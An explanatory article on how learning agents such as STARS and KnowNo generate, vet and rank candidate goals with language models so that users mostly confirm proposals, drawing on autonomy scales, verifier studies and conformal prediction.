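# Human oversight by accepting or rejecting candidates that a learning agent has already checked

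## From instructing an agent to confirming its proposals

A robot or software agent that learns new tasks from its user has to find out what the finished task should look like. The user can state the goal in their own words (explicit instruction), or the agent can propose a goal for the user to accept or reject (confirmation). Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have made such proposals easy to produce, and researchers have used these models to let users oversee what an agent learns mostly by confirming its proposals rather than giving instructions.

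*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent controlling a simulated one-armed robot that is learning to tidy a kitchen. When it comes to a mug in the dish rack, the agent asks whether the mug belongs in the cupboard, with the cupboard closed afterwards, and the user says yes. Without the proposal, the user would have had to compose something like "the goal is that the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is ...", which is fifteen words instead of one. More importantly, the user would have had to remember the cupboard door, distinguish this mug from one on the table (which counts as dirty and goes in the dishwasher or the sink), and phrase the goal so that the agent's parser could read it.

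The method behind the question is STARS, short for Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection. Its designers added it to an agent that had previously learned everything by being told.

### Learning a task by being told

That older agent comes from a field called interactive task learning. In *Interactive Task Learning* (2017), Laird, Gluck and colleagues write that the field aims to build agents that learn the definition of a task as well as how to perform it better, both from a human instructor and while attempting the task. *VAL* (2023), which describes a later system from another group, adds that the knowledge should carry over to new situations and stay in a form that the teacher can inspect and change.

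Mininger, in *Expanding Task Diversity in Explanation-Based Interactive Task Learning*, describes a lesson with one such agent, Rosie. The instructor types "Discard the soda", and Rosie has no task by that name. It starts anyway, gets stuck because it has no goal, and asks for one. The instructor replies that the goal is for the soda to be in the garbage, which Rosie turns into a logical relation between two objects. Rosie treats the soda as a blank that any object could fill because it appeared in the original command, and makes the garbage a fixed part of what "discard" means because it did not. Rosie therefore needs no new lesson when it is later told to discard a newspaper. Rosie then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and asks what to do next only if the search fails.

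Even when an agent needs only one lesson per task, the instructor has to talk a lot, because each gap in the agent's knowledge takes a sentence to fill. One lesson is still very little by the standards of machine learning, where a new skill may take thousands of demonstrations. *The Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning* describes how Rosie starts a new exchange for each unfamiliar word. The instructor also has to word the sentences correctly. Mininger assumed an expert instructor and acknowledged that there might be only one or two correct ways to describe a concept, some of them esoteric.

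Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, counted the instructions and words needed to teach an agent to put away thirty objects in a kitchen. Teaching by instruction alone took 76 instructions and 757 words. When the agent planned its own actions, it needed only 40 instructions but still 603 words, because planning removed short commands of about four words each, such as "pick up milk". Fourteen of the remaining instructions, totalling 76 words, name the task and its subtasks. The other 26 or so describe goals, at about twenty words each. More planning could not shorten these descriptions, because the agent needs a goal before it can search for actions.

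### A language model as substitute teacher

In that study, Kirk and colleagues compared human instruction, search and a language model as sources of task knowledge. Human instruction was strong on every criterion except cost. Search did well on cost and, given an accurate model of the robot's actions, was correct, but it could not supply goals. A language model could supply both goals and actions for a huge range of everyday tasks, and they spent less than ten dollars in total on OpenAI's GPT-3, a model now several generations old. However, they marked the relevance and correctness of its knowledge as uncertain.

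The attraction is easier to see against the history. Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023), in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, point to years of work on hand-coding knowledge, learning from experience and learning from instruction, none of which had made task knowledge routine and cheap to acquire on a large scale. A language model seemed to offer it on request. But the model has never been in this kitchen, and the text it learned from mostly describes people, who have two hands. An answer from it is useful to the agent only if it meets four requirements:

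1. The agent can interpret it, which means that the grammar and vocabulary are within reach of its parser.
2. It fits the situation, so that every object it mentions is one the agent can perceive. A goal that involves a cabinet fails where the robot can see no cabinet.
3. It matches the agent's body and abilities. Putting the dish rack away fails if the robot cannot grab the rack.
4. It agrees with the preferences of this particular user.

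An answer that meets the first three is viable, meaning that the agent could act on it, though not necessarily that it should. Kirk, Wray and Laird illustrate the difference with a household robot that has to put away a can of beans. If the robot can reach the sink, the cupboard and the pantry, all three destinations are viable. Hardly anybody wants beans stored in the sink, so only the cupboard and the pantry are reasonable, meaning that some user would want them. A given home usually has one proper place for the beans, and only putting them there is situationally relevant, meaning that it is viable and is what this user wants here.

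The grades show which part of the judgement needs a person. The agent can test the first three requirements itself, using its parser, its view of the room and its record of what it can grab. It cannot learn where this household keeps its beans from those resources or from the model's training text. Kirk and colleagues therefore want to reserve oversight "for knowledge only a human can provide".

In practice the division is less clear. Putting beans in the sink would pass all three of the agent's tests, so either the language model's common sense or the user's has to rule out proposals that are merely silly. There are also facts that the robot cannot perceive. In one condition of the 2022 kitchen study, the agent took the model's first answer for each object without asking anyone, and it failed on sixteen objects. Three of those failures came from trying to close a bin that had no lid, a mismatch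 with the situation. Two came from choosing the cupboard over the pantry, a matter of preference. Three more came from putting bottles and cans in the fridge, a viable action that was wrong because they were empty, which the agent did not know. A user would catch the last two kinds of mistake with the same "no", so the fourth requirement covers what the user knows about the situation as well as what the user likes.

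### Template-based prompting

Before STARS, the same group tried to get usable answers through the wording of the request. In template-based prompting, the agent uses a prepared text with blanks. The text opens with a worked example in which a package in a mailroom is addressed to Gary, the goal is for it to be in Gary's office, and three steps get it there. The agent fills the blanks with its own situation, for example that it is tidying a kitchen and sees a plastic bottle on the counter. GPT-3 continued the pattern, giving the recycling bin as the goal and two steps for getting the bottle there. The worked example steers the model towards short goal statements that the agent can parse and actions that the robot can perform.

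For each object, the agent tried to collect three different goals. The model often repeated itself, so the agent queried it up to ten times and raised its temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. The agent then proposed the goals to the user one at a time, starting with the one whose words the model had assigned the highest probability. For a glass in the dish rack, it first proposed putting the glass in the dishwasher and switching the dishwasher on, which the user rejected. It then proposed putting the glass in the cupboard and closing the door, which the user accepted. If the user rejected all three goals, the agent fell back on explicit instruction and asked for a description.

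Here the user was already confirming candidates (goals, plans or actions that the agent proposes), but the candidates were unchecked. Kirk and colleagues report that the templates often produced answers that broke one or more of the first three requirements. The user had to catch these as well as state preferences, and had to supply a correct goal when none of the candidates was suitable. Judging a candidate could also require knowing the robot's physical limits. In one exchange from their earlier study, the agent asked whether it should pick up a plate from the dish rack, which would seem the obvious first step to a person. The user refused and told the agent to open the cupboard, because this robot cannot open a door while it is holding something.

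The group concluded that an embodied agent could not practically depend on so much correction. STARS moves the checking to the agent, which tests, repairs and discards candidates before the user sees any. With this vetting, users in the group's experiments mostly just indicated a preference.

### Confirmation on the scale of automation

Engineers had terms for such arrangements long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, contains a ten-level scale of how a human and a computer can divide a job. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reproduce the levels in *Human control of AI systems*. The table below paraphrases the levels and applies them to the mug.

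| Level | Division of the work | The mug in the dish rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job over for execution | The user states the goal in full |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The agent lists cupboard, sink and dishwasher |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the human may ignore | The agent gives the list and recommends the cupboard |
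| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | The agent names the cupboard and leaves the rest to the user |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out on approval | The agent asks about the cupboard and acts after a yes |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and gives the human ample time to stop it | The agent announces the cupboard and acts unless the user objects |
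| 7 | The computer does the whole job, then reports | The user hears about it afterwards |
| 8–10 | The computer reports only on request (8), decides what to report (9), or also decides whether to do the job (10) | The user may never hear about it |

A yes-or-no question about a goal is level 5. If the agent showed several candidates and let the user pick, it would be at level 2 or 3, and the fallback drops it to level 1. Once the agent has its goal, it plans and performs the steps without asking, which is closer to level 7. A STARS agent can therefore pass through several levels while handling one mug, so a level describes a single decision better than a whole agent. Tsamados and colleagues report a related criticism from the literature, that the scale ignores changes of level during operation. They add that there is no proper guidance on applying it in different settings.

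A more serious gap for this subject is that the scale doesn't account for vetting, which affects how demanding an approval is. Template-based prompting and STARS, each with a user in the loop, both have the user approve a goal, and both sit at level 5. But with template-based prompting, the older system, the user had to work out whether the robot could carry out the proposal at all.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a newer scheme for agents built on language models, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The difference between consultant and approver is almost exactly the difference between instruction and confirmation. An agent writing a report may ask a consultant to describe what the report needs, but it asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already picked, and offers alternatives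 if the answer is no. STARS asks its user the kind of question an approver gets, but it asks about every new kind of object, whereas an agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme contacts the approver only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. Both this scheme and the 1978 scale remain in use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to sort a company's agents by risk, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own levels to the 1978 scale.

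### The whole loop

In STARS, learning the goal for one object runs as follows.

1. The user names a task, such as tidying the kitchen, and its subtasks. The agent comes to an object for which it has no goal.
2. The agent fills in a prompt template with the task, the place and the object, and retrieves a range of candidate goals from the language model.
3. The agent vets the candidates. It tests each one against its parser, its surroundings and its abilities, asks the model to repair those that fail, and discards what it still cannot use.
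4. The survivors form a shortlist. The language model picks the most reasonable goal on it, and the agent puts that goal to the user.
5. The user answers yes or no. After a no, the agent removes the rejected goal and the model picks again from the rest; if the user rejects them all, the user states the goal.
6. The agent plans a way to reach the accepted goal, carries it out, and stores both the goal and the way of reaching it. The next time it meets such an object in the same circumstances, it acts without consulting the model or the user.

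## How the agent generates, checks and repairs candidates

STARS checks goals but not actions. Kirk and colleagues had earlier found that a robot using prompt templates could retrieve correct actions from a language model 97% of the time, but that the goals were often unusable. In a technical appendix, they print the prompts and answers for one object, the mug in the dish rack, and show how the agent gets from one prompt to a set of goals it could act on.

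### Thirteen goals from one prompt

The agent comes across the mug while unloading the dish rack. It fills in a template, as in template-based prompting, and GPT-3 continues the text from where the goal should begin.

GPT-3 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always picks the most likely token, it produces a goal in which the mug is in the dishwasher and the dishwasher is turned on. This first answer is wrong because this user wants mugs from the dish rack to go in the cupboard.

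The agent then looks for the points where the model could easily have continued differently. Wherever the chosen token had a probability below 90%, the agent swaps in each alternative above 5% and has the model finish the sentence from there. After "the mug is in the", GPT-3 gave "dish" (the first half of "dishwasher") a probability of 48%, "cup" 27%, "cabinet" 21% and "sink" 2%, so the agent tries "cup" and "cabinet" but not "sink".

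The "cup" branch leads to the goal the user wants, with the mug in the cupboard and the cupboard closed. The sentence describing that goal also has uncertain points. A full stop after "cupboard" had a probability of 12%, and that branch gives a goal that leaves out the door. Where the model wrote "cup" for the second time, "dish" had a probability of 19%, and that branch gives a goal with the mug in the cupboard and the dish rack empty. The agent can repeat the procedure up to three levels deep, but it opens the second round of branches only on answers whose tokens so far have an average probability above 85%. Kirk and colleagues chose these thresholds after pilot experiments, and lower ones would produce many more goals.

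For the mug, the search ends with 13 goals. Five put it in the dishwasher, four in the dish rack, three in the cupboard and one in a cabinet. Over the 35 objects in the kitchen, the tree search retrieved 243 goals, compared with 93 for template-based prompting.

### Testing the goals before using them

The agent next simulates trying to learn from each goal. It uses the same routines it would use for a person's instruction, so a goal fails in the simulation for the same reason it would fail in use. The simulation covers the three requirements for viability. The parser flags any word it has no definition for, and the agent checks that it can observe each object and that the object has the properties the goal requires. For example, an object must be "grabbable" to end up inside something else. The agent gets these properties from its stored knowledge about types of object and from what it perceives.

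Four of the 13 goals pass and nine fail.

| Outcome | Goals | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | 4 | Mug in the cupboard, cupboard closed | It passes every test |
| Uninterpretable | 4 | Mug in the dishwasher, dishwasher turned on | The parser cannot interpret the sentence |
| Unknown word | 1 | Mug in the dishwasher, dishwasher "started" | The agent has no definition of "started" |
| Unseen object | 1 | Mug in the cabinet, cabinet closed | The robot can see no cabinet in this kitchen |
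| Impossible for the object | 3 | Mug in the dish rack, dish rack in the cupboard | The robot cannot grab the dish rack |

Of the 13 goals, the cabinet goal had the highest average probability, at 0.937, compared with 0.935 for the correct goal. An agent that chose the goal with the highest average probability would have looked for a cabinet that isn't there.

Kirk and colleagues contrast STARS with Inner Monologue, a 2022 robot system that prompts its language model for a new response when an action fails. STARS tests all the goals before using any of them, so a bad goal uses some computation instead of causing a failed attempt in the kitchen.

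### Sending failed goals back with a reason

The agent tries to repair a goal if the problem is an unseen object, an unknown word or an object that lacks a required property. It has a prompt template for each of these problems, with an example of a successful repair. In the template for unseen objects, a goal puts a package on a shelf, the robot replies that it cannot see a shelf, and a corrected goal puts the package in the closet. The agent adds its own failed goal for the mug to the end of this template, followed by the reply "No. Cannot see a cabinet." GPT-3 then writes a new goal, and the agent runs the tree search again from this prompt.

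The objection about the cabinet produces five goals, none of which mentions a cabinet. One puts the mug in a closed drawer, another puts it in a sink full of water, and the agent sets the other three aside as duplicates. The objection "No. Unknown word started." produces three more ways of saying that the dishwasher is running, all duplicates. The objection that the rack is not grabbable produces a goal that leaves the mug in the dish rack and a duplicate of the cupboard goal. The agent runs the same tests on the new goals. If a repaired goal fails, the agent tries to repair it again, but it stops after the second attempt to keep the exchange from going on forever.

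Six viable goals come out of this process:

- the mug is in the cupboard;
- the mug is in the cupboard, with the cupboard closed;
- the mug is in the dishwasher;
- the mug is in the dishwasher, with the dishwasher closed;
- the mug is in the drawer, with the drawer closed;
- the mug is in the dish rack.

A language model then picks the one that the agent will propose to the user.

Repair did little for this mug, since the correct goal had already passed in the first round and the two additions were a drawer and the place where the mug already was. It mattered more across the whole kitchen, where the extra queries added about 120 goals to the roughly 245 from the first searches. When the agent took the top-ranked answer from the tree search without first checking the set, it had a usable goal for 24 of the 35 objects. Analysis and repair raised that to 33.

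### The quality of the raw answers

Kirk and colleagues classified every answer the language model returned in the three tasks they tested. The last column of the table below follows from their figures, assuming the agent discards all the non-viable answers and nothing else.

| Task | Not viable | Situationally relevant | Situationally relevant among viable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | over 70% | 13% | over 43% |
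| Store groceries | 58% | 14% | about 33% |
| Organise an office | 85% | 5% | about 33% |

Vetting roughly doubles or triples the share of answers that the user wants, and in the office it raises that share more than sixfold. The user would still reject over half of the viable answers.

These figures are for GPT-3, which wrote both the first answers and the repairs, and they don't measure current models. They also depend on the search, which deliberately collects continuations to which the model gave lower probability. The template method had a higher share of situationally relevant answers than STARS, but it retrieved so few answers in total that only 15 of the 35 kitchen objects got even one, whereas with STARS every object got at least one. The broad search lowers the average quality of the answers but makes it more likely that the right one is among them. That tradeoff makes sense only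 if the agent can sort the answers with little effort.

A better language model would still give some non-viable answers, because viability also depends on the agent. Many of the failures in the office came from wording that did not match the agent's terms for that office, such as "desk drawers" where the agent had only "drawers", a difference a person would hardly notice. A newer model could make the same mistake unless the prompt listed the words the agent can handle.

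### Unwanted goals that pass and useful goals that disappear

Five of the six viable goals for the mug are not what the user wants. Two put it in the dishwasher, which would be sensible if it were dirty, but the robot cannot tell a clean mug from a dirty one. A third does not account for the cupboard door. A fourth puts the mug in the drawer, which is an odd place for it. The fifth, having the mug in the dish rack, is already true, and it passes because none of the tests checks whether a goal would change anything. The robot could carry out all five, so the user has to reject them.

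The agent can also discard goals that the user might have wanted, and these mistakes are harder to spot because the user never sees the discarded goals. Somebody who has just filled the dishwasher may want it "turned on", but the parser could not interpret that goal, and the agent has no repair template for uninterpretable goals. The goal with the mug in the cupboard and the dish rack empty describes rather well the result of unloading a dish rack, which was the subtask the user had set. It failed because the agent's concept of "empty" covers only things that can hold liquid, such as a water pitcher. Many people say "cabinet" for what this agent calls a cupboard, but the agent reported a missing object instead of matching the two, and the model offered drawers and sinks.

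One sentence from the user could have cleared up any of these. The older agent, Rosie, would have asked about an unfamiliar word. STARS sends the problem to the language model instead, which spares the user a question, but the agent loses a chance to learn what "started" means. The user can't tell from the proposals whether the agent considered running the dishwasher and dropped the idea or never considered it.

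If none of the surviving goals is right, the agent falls back on explicit instruction, as it did for one of the 12 objects in the office. But the user's sentence goes through the same parser, so typing that the dishwasher should be turned on would presumably run into the same problem, though the user would then know about it. If a tolerable goal survives and the user accepts it, the user may never see the better one that the agent discarded.

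It is unclear how often this happens, because Kirk and colleagues sorted the non-viable answers by type of mismatch and not by whether a user would have wanted them. Other automatic checkers have a similar weakness. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes an audit that gave different verifiers (programs or models that judge whether an answer is correct) rewritten versions of 4,990 correct answers. Acceptance rates differed by 41.3 percentage points between verifiers, and the remaining errors were concentrated in differences of spacing and punctuation.

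### Using a language model as the checker

A second language model could easily read "turned on", and might also point out that a mug already in the dish rack needs no goal to put it there. The STARS group has had some success with this kind of checking. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) had GPT-4 write formal descriptions of puzzles about measuring out water with unmarked containers, then prompted it to review its work as a specialist in correcting other analysts. In one draft, the goal required four gallons in a container that holds two. The revised version required four gallons in total and kept each container within its capacity. Wray and colleagues attribute the precision of the final descriptions mainly to these review steps, although they tried only one family of puzzles and generally ran each condition once.

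A year later, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) were more cautious in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*. They note that a model's review of its own answer may be as unreliable as the answer, so the review might itself need reviewing, and so on without end.

Whether such a check is worth having depends partly on the task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, using a measure they call verifier gain:

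gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

The measure is how much one would gain by generating answers until the verifier accepts one. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions of commonsense or specialist knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as supplying it. This fits the success with the water puzzles, where a wrong amount contradicts the stated capacities. Deciding where a mug belongs seems more like a commonsense question, and a model that proposes the wrong place has no obvious advantage in checking its proposal.

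STARS avoids this problem by testing goals against facts that the language model was never given. If "correct" means situationally relevant, the figures for the kitchen imply a gain of about 30 percentage points (from 13% to over 43%). Lu and colleagues' figures are not directly comparable because they tested different tasks. But the comparison shows why a simple lookup can be a useful check, since the agent has information that the model lacks, such as whether there is a cabinet in the room.

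### Mistakes that generator and checker share

A model is an especially poor judge of its own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. To test whether the models were just lenient, Jin and colleagues also had each one judge wrong answers from the other five, without revealing where an answer came from. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it.

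The 71% figure should not be applied to kitchens, because false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The models' preference for their own errors is more relevant to an agent that repairs its candidates. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the model's approval, while fewer than 6% had been corrected. A STARS repair starts from an objection from outside the language model, so it doesn't rely on GPT-3 to detect its own mistake.

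Telling the checker to look harder did not solve the problem. When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the question again, it repeated the original error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79% of cases. They had more success when the model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. A fresh copy of the model then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and its observation decided the verdict. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best method that hid the proposed answer. STARS's search for a cabinet similarly reduces a judgement about the whole goal to one observation that can prove the goal wrong.

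Using a different model as the checker helps only partly, because even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. A checker that makes the same mistake as the generator will mark the wrong answer as correct. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of another model family, and that a verifier accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the generator's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, whichever company made them.

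Errors also become harder to catch as generators improve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both to solve problems and to check the solutions. One large verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. Wrong solutions from weak generators tended to contain contradictions or other visible slips, while those from strong generators built a coherent argument on an early mistake. If household goals follow the same pattern, replacing GPT-3 with a current model would produce fewer errors like putting a dish rack in a cupboard, but the remaining errors would look much more sensible. The models in these studies are well behind today's best, and better verifiers may catch more. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was only slightly better than a much smaller model at checking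 solutions from strong generators.

Language models also wrongly discard good candidates, as the STARS agent does when it lacks a word. The verifiers in that study rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got the wrong reference answer. This mistake appeared in 39% of the written checks that wrongly rejected solutions to hard problems.

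### Trained verifiers and combined checks

Another option is to train a verifier on examples of the generator's errors. A small network and little data can be enough. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes a single-layer verifier trained to spot a language model's mistakes in strings of matching brackets. The researchers collected 441 prompts on which the model had gone wrong and used the model's internal representations as the verifier's input. The verifier classified new strings with 93% accuracy on average. A parser could locate the errors for the training data, because brackets either match or they don't. For goals in a kitchen, somebody would first have to label a collection of good and bad ones, and the labels would depend on the household. STARS needs no such training, which matters for an agent that has to learn a new task on the spot.

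Some newer systems use both kinds of check. *PerceptTwin* (2026) builds a simulation of a robot's surroundings and runs the robot's plans in it. Hard-coded rules flag any step whose preconditions do not hold, much like STARS's tests. A language model then compares the scene before and after the plan and judges, among other things, whether the result fits human preferences. The record of what changed in the simulation gives it more evidence than the wording of the plan would, but it still has to guess what an individual user prefers.

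Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, examined which part of such a combination improves results most. Their system generates several candidates, removes any that fail a few hard checks, and ranks the rest by a weighted mixture of softer scores, some of them from language models. They tested it on robot plans, two kinds of programming task and questions about retrieved documents. The largest improvements came from applying hard checks to several candidates, which raised the safety of generated code by up to 28 points and the share of document answers that were both correct and safe by up to 21 points. The benefit was greatest where the first candidate was often bad, and it disappeared or became slightly negative where the first candidate was already good. The share of non-viable answers from GPT-3 suggests that STARS was working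 in the range where such checks help.

Ramesh and Huang reserve hard checks for properties that every acceptable candidate must have. The grabbing test in STARS fits that description, because a robot that cannot lift the rack cannot put it away. The language test fits less well, since a sentence that the parser cannot interpret may still describe the right goal. Ramesh and Huang also acknowledge that a hard check covers only what its rules can express. For example, a robot's planned movement can be physically possible and still not achieve the goal.

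The softer scores were meant to cover the rest, but choosing and weighting them separately for each task had no measurable benefit over simpler methods such as equal weights. After the hard checks removed the failures, the remaining candidates scored so similarly that different weights rarely changed which one ranked first.

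## How the agent chooses which candidates to show

Vetting left six viable goals for the mug in the dish rack, but the user wanted only one. STARS proposes one goal at a time and asks about every new kind of object. KnowNo, a planning system for robots, lists the plausible options and asks the user only if there is more than one.

### Picking one goal from a numbered list

In STARS, the agent gives the language model the task, the place, the object and a numbered list of viable goals, and asks which goal is the most reasonable. The prompt opens with a short example in which a package belongs in the closet and not on the floor. The model replies with a single number. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 for this step because its choices were better and more consistent than GPT-3's. They kept GPT-3 for the tree search because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time.

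For the mug, GPT-4 chose the cupboard with the door closed, and the user accepted. Template-based prompting ranks goals by average probability and would have put "the mug is in the dish rack" first, at 0.971 compared with 0.935 for the closed cupboard. That sentence probably scored well because the prompt had just described the mug as being there, which made the text easy to predict even though the goal was pointless.

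The order of the list also matters, because GPT-4 seemed to have a small bias towards the last option. The agent therefore lists the goals from least to most probable, so that the bias favours the likelier ones. For the mug, this put the pointless dish-rack goal last, but GPT-4 chose the fifth of the six goals. GPT-4 also occasionally gave different answers to identical lists, even with the temperature at zero.

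When the user rejects a goal, the model picks another from those remaining. The agent makes at most five proposals before it asks for a description, so it could not have shown the user all six goals for the mug.

Kirk and colleagues also ran the agent without a user, which shows how good the first choice was. The table gives the share of each task that the agent completed when it took the most probable goal and when the language model chose the goal.

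| Task | Unvetted goals, most probable | Unvetted goals, model chooses | Vetted goals, most probable | Vetted goals, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 50% | 40% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Organise an office | 21.4% | 21.4% | 64.3% | 92.9% |

GPT-4's choice of goal helped only when the list had already been vetted. GPT-4 had no way of knowing which goals this robot could carry out, so from an unvetted list it could easily pick a sensible goal that the robot couldn't use.

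In the kitchen, having the model choose among the goals did not help even after vetting, because the model had no information about which dishes were dirty. For a mug on the counter, it chose between the sink and the cupboard more or less arbitrarily. Completion rose to 92.5% when Kirk and colleagues told it to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, bottles and cans were empty, and non-perishable food belonged in the pantry.

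With a user present, the agent made 51 proposals for the 35 kitchen objects and 16 proposals for the 15 groceries. The first proposal was therefore right for at least 19 of the kitchen objects and for all but one of the groceries. But the agent still had to ask the user about each object, because a numbered answer from GPT-4 doesn't include a measure of the model's confidence.

### Turning confidence into a list

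KnowNo uses the model's confidence to decide whether to ask the user for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The robot should ask which bowl the user means, but not when there is only one.

A language model writes four different options for the robot's next step. The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model for the letter of the correct option and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter.

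Using letters avoids giving longer plans lower scores. Scoring whole sentences does this because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ren and colleagues tested both methods on instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", for which the options varied most in length. With sentence scores, the lists averaged 4.06 options and the robot asked for help every time. With letters, they averaged 2.17 options and the robot asked 79% of the time. Adjusting the sentence scores for length, much as template-based prompting does, made no difference.

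The letter probabilities are still unreliable, because language models are often confident when they are wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to build a list containing the right answer with a chosen probability. Such a list is a prediction set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. For a success rate of 85%, ε is 0.15.
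2. Collect N calibration cases and mark the right option in each.
3. Give each case a score, which is one minus the confidence that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. In a new case, list every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q.

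With 400 calibration cases and ε = 0.15, the calculation is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.80. The list then includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.20. If the five options have confidences of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the list contains the first two, and the robot asks the user to choose between them. If the first option had a confidence of 0.85 instead, no other option could reach 0.20, and the robot would act without asking.

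The method works because a new case is one more draw from the same source as the 400 old ones. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st old score is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. When that happens, the model's confidence in the right option is at least 0.20, so that option is on the list. This argument does not require the confidences to be accurate. If the model is poor, the score threshold rises and the lists get longer.

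Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of confidence until their total passes 85%. In the example, the first two options add up to 80%, so the simpler rule would also include the third. This rule relies on the model's confidences being accurate, so when they aren't, it can produce needlessly long lists and still miss the target.

A higher target also means longer lists. For 95% success, q would be the 381st score. If that score were 0.90, the list would contain the three options with a confidence of at least 0.10. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes this as hedging a prediction by offering more options.

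### What the guarantee assumes

The threshold's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so it no longer applies if the robot moves to a household with different habits. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 cases for their experiments, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. The three STARS tasks together have only 58 different objects, so an agent like STARS would finish learning long before it had enough cases to calibrate on. It also stops asking about objects whose goals it has learned, so the remaining cases may differ from those it started with.

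The 85% figure is an average over all the calibration sets the robot might have collected, so an unlucky set of 400 could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, chosen so that the robot reaches the target with 99% of possible calibration sets. In the example, their formula would move the threshold from the 341st score to roughly the 357th.

The guarantee also assumes a user who always picks the right option when it is on the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of user, an expert verifier and a random guesser. The expert is right exactly as often as the list contains the right answer, but the guesser's accuracy also falls as the list grows. With a list of two, the guesser would be right at most half the time, however carefully the system had calibrated the list. Real users fall in between, and some approve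 proposals without looking.

Finally, the robot has to perceive the objects correctly and carry out the chosen step. The threshold covers only mistakes in choosing what to do.

### How often KnowNo succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots in two main settings. In the first, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes, only some of which appeared in the prompt. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed often ambiguous instructions to fetch things, put them away or throw them out. Both robots used PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues adjusted the simpler rule until it chose correct plans as often as KnowNo did in simulation.

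| Setting and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Average list length | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | none | never |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
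| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | none | never |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both settings and asked for help less often than the simpler rule. In the kitchen, it completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because the robot's actions succeeded only about 86% of the time.

The robot still asked for help often, needing it at least once in 92% of sorting trials. Many of the instructions were ambiguous by design, and a robot that never asked got well under half of the sorting plans right. In simulation, how often the robot asked depended on the kind of ambiguity. With a target of 85%, it asked in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual name for a colour or object, and in 69% when the instruction left the direction open, as in "next to the green bowl".

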